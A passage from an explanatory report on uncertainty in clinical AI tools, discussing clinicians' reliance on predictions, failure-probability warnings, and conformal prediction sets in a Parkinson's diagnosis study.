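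People did respond to the figure, but only slightly. If the model had been 95% accurate, they would have rejected 18% of its predictions when only 5% were wrong, so at least 13 of every 18 rejections would have been mistakes. Someone who cannot tell which predictions are wrong does best by always following the model if it is more accurate than they are, and never following it if it is less accurate.

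In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Castillo and Monreale (2022) varied the accuracy of a tool in a game without telling the players how accurate it was. The players' behaviour matched the tool's accuracy more closely than their answers to a later survey did, so they seem to have been only partly aware of how good the tool was.

There is little evidence from clinicians. To model how nurses rely on AI, Tajima had to fit the effect of accuracy to data from the speed-dating task. Tajima also cites Kücking and colleagues' study of 223 physicians and nurses who assessed wounds. Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect advice made the participants less accurate. The study varied whether the advice was correct, but not what the participants knew about its accuracy.

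None of these studies showed participants a failure probability under disturbance, and no other experiment seems to have done so. The claim that such a figure would earn clinicians' trust or improve their decisions is therefore a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of clinicians the same cases and showing the figure to only one group. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 60% in the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians catch, they would need about 130 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group, compared with 46 in total in the CORONET study.

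A stated failure probability might be most useful after a tool's first mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that trust sometimes collapsed after users saw errors, even when the tool was performing as well as expected. A tool that fails on 5% of patients has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 40 patients. A doctor who knew this in advance would have less reason to abandon the tool after one failure.

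### Why a population figure does not settle one case

A hospital can use the pmi to choose between tools, because the hospital will use its chosen tool on the whole population that the figure describes. But a doctor wants to know whether the recommendation is right for a particular patient. If a patient at hospital A is receiving treatment that distorts blood counts, the 30% failure probability for such patients is a better guide than the pmi of 4.9%.

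A tool's prediction matters most when the doctor disagrees with it, and which of them is more likely to be right depends on both error rates. Suppose the tool is wrong on 5% of patients and the doctor on 10%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 14% of patients, and the tool is right in 68% of those cases. If the doctor is instead wrong on only 3% of patients, the same tool is right in just 37% of disagreements.

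Warnings on individual recommendations can help both of them. Suppose a warning appears for 80% of the tool's mistakes and 10% of its correct recommendations. With a pmi of 5%, about 30% of the recommendations with a warning are wrong, compared with 1.2% of those without one.

A high local failure probability, or a calibrated probability close to the tool's threshold, could serve as a warning and prompt the doctor to repeat a blood test, whatever the cause of the doubt. For patients unlike those in the training data, Kelly proposes that the tool should report more uncertainty, and that above some level it should make no recommendation and refer the case to a person.

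These warnings might all have missed the problem in Daniel's case, because CORONET has no input for recent chemotherapy. Its recommendation to discharge him might have been stable under laboratory noise, its estimate of his COVID-19 risk could have been well calibrated, and his measurements might not have looked unusual. Stating next to the recommendation that it covers only COVID-19 would have been more useful than any of the three scores.

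### Conformal prediction

A tool can also show uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of labels, chosen to include the true label for a stated share of patients, such as 95%, called the coverage. The set grows longer as the model's probabilities separate the possible labels less clearly.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose prediction set at the 95% level is {B, D}, and explains that the disease is B or D with 95% probability. But the 95% is how often such sets include the true disease across many patients, and the chance for this patient may be much higher or lower. Many doctors would also read the figure as this patient's probability, which the method doesn't support.

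In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 171 had an atypical Parkinsonian disorder or a related condition, and 410 were healthy. The typical record lacked about three-quarters of the entries the models could use.

The model's most probable diagnosis was right for 89.3% of records, but answering "Parkinson's" every time would be right for 83.1%. The model recognized only 10.3% of the atypical cases.

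To build sets instead, Bi and colleagues kept aside some patients with known diagnoses for calibration. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each possible diagnosis a score of 1 minus the model's probability for it, so that a low score means strong support.
2. Find a cut-off for each diagnosis from the calibration patients who have it. With n such patients and a target coverage of 1 − α, the standard cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest.
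3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than its cut-off.

In their invented example, the model gives a patient probabilities of 0.60 for Parkinson's, 0.30 for an atypical disorder and 0.10 for being healthy. The scores are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. If the cut-offs are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.75, the set contains Parkinson's and the atypical disorder.

The targets were 90% coverage for Parkinson's and for healthy people, and 95% for atypical disorders. Bi and colleagues compared several ways of building the sets, testing each person three times.

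| Method | Parkinson's included | Atypical included | Healthy included | Average number of labels | Sets with all three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis only | 98.6% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 1 | 0% |
| Basic conformal sets | 93.1% | 98.1% | 93.3% | 1.85 | 13.8% |
| All labels from 21 analyses | 98.7% | 100% | over 99% | 2.29 | 31.7% |
| Scores from the 21 analyses merged first | 89.9% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 1.81 | 9.1% |
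| Merged scores, with some sets enlarged | 100% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 2.04 | 22.0% |

(The 21 analyses used different models and assumptions about the missing entries. The last method adds labels where leaving one out could be especially harmful.)

The basic sets are an improvement for people with atypical disorders, whose diagnosis the model usually missed when it gave only one. However, a method can also reach high coverage by listing a diagnosis for almost every record. The method that collects labels from all 21 analyses never missed an atypical disorder, but it listed that possibility for 97.5% of all records.

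### Why average coverage is not a guarantee for one patient

With merged scores, the sets included the right label for 96.7% of people with atypical disorders. But when a set contained only "atypical", it was wrong in 180 of 298 cases, or 60%. Both figures are correct, because coverage measures how often the set includes a known diagnosis, while a doctor has only the set and wants to know the diagnosis. Only 1.8% of the other records received an "atypical" set by mistake, but atypical disorders are so rare that these mistakes outnumbered the correct sets. If atypical disorders made up 1% of patients instead of 5%, with everything else unchanged, about 89% of "atypical" sets would be wrong.

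Coverage also differs between patients with the same diagnosis. With the last method in the table, coverage for healthy people was 90.7% overall, just above the 90% target, but it was 81% for those in the quarter of records with the most important information missing and 97% for the rest. A doctor reading a nearly empty record who relied on the target would underestimate the risk of failure by about half.

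The calibration sample adds uncertainty. Bi and colleagues set each cut-off for atypical disorders from only about 34 people. With so few, the standard rule for 95% coverage sets the cut-off at the highest score among them. The guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration samples, so a hospital that calibrates once with 34 patients has a 17% chance of true coverage below 95%. The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble the calibration patients.

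Where information was scarcest, the method that collects labels from all 21 analyses listed all three possibilities for 96.5% of records. These lists did not overstate what was known, but a doctor could not use them to narrow the diagnosis.

Bi and colleagues also tried to predict which single-label sets were wrong. They combined six warning signs, including missing information and disagreement between models, into one reliability score. The combined score gave better estimates of the chance of error, but a simple measure of the model's confidence was slightly better at ranking the sets from most to least reliable. A hospital that wants to send the most doubtful cases to a specialist needs a good ranking, so the simpler measure would serve it better here.

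No clinicians used the prediction sets in this study. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the theory does not determine how a person should use a prediction set. A set containing "Parkinson's" and "atypical" doesn't show which is more likely, and a doctor who has to choose a treatment needs to know that. The probabilities that produced the set do show this, so a tool could display them alongside the set.
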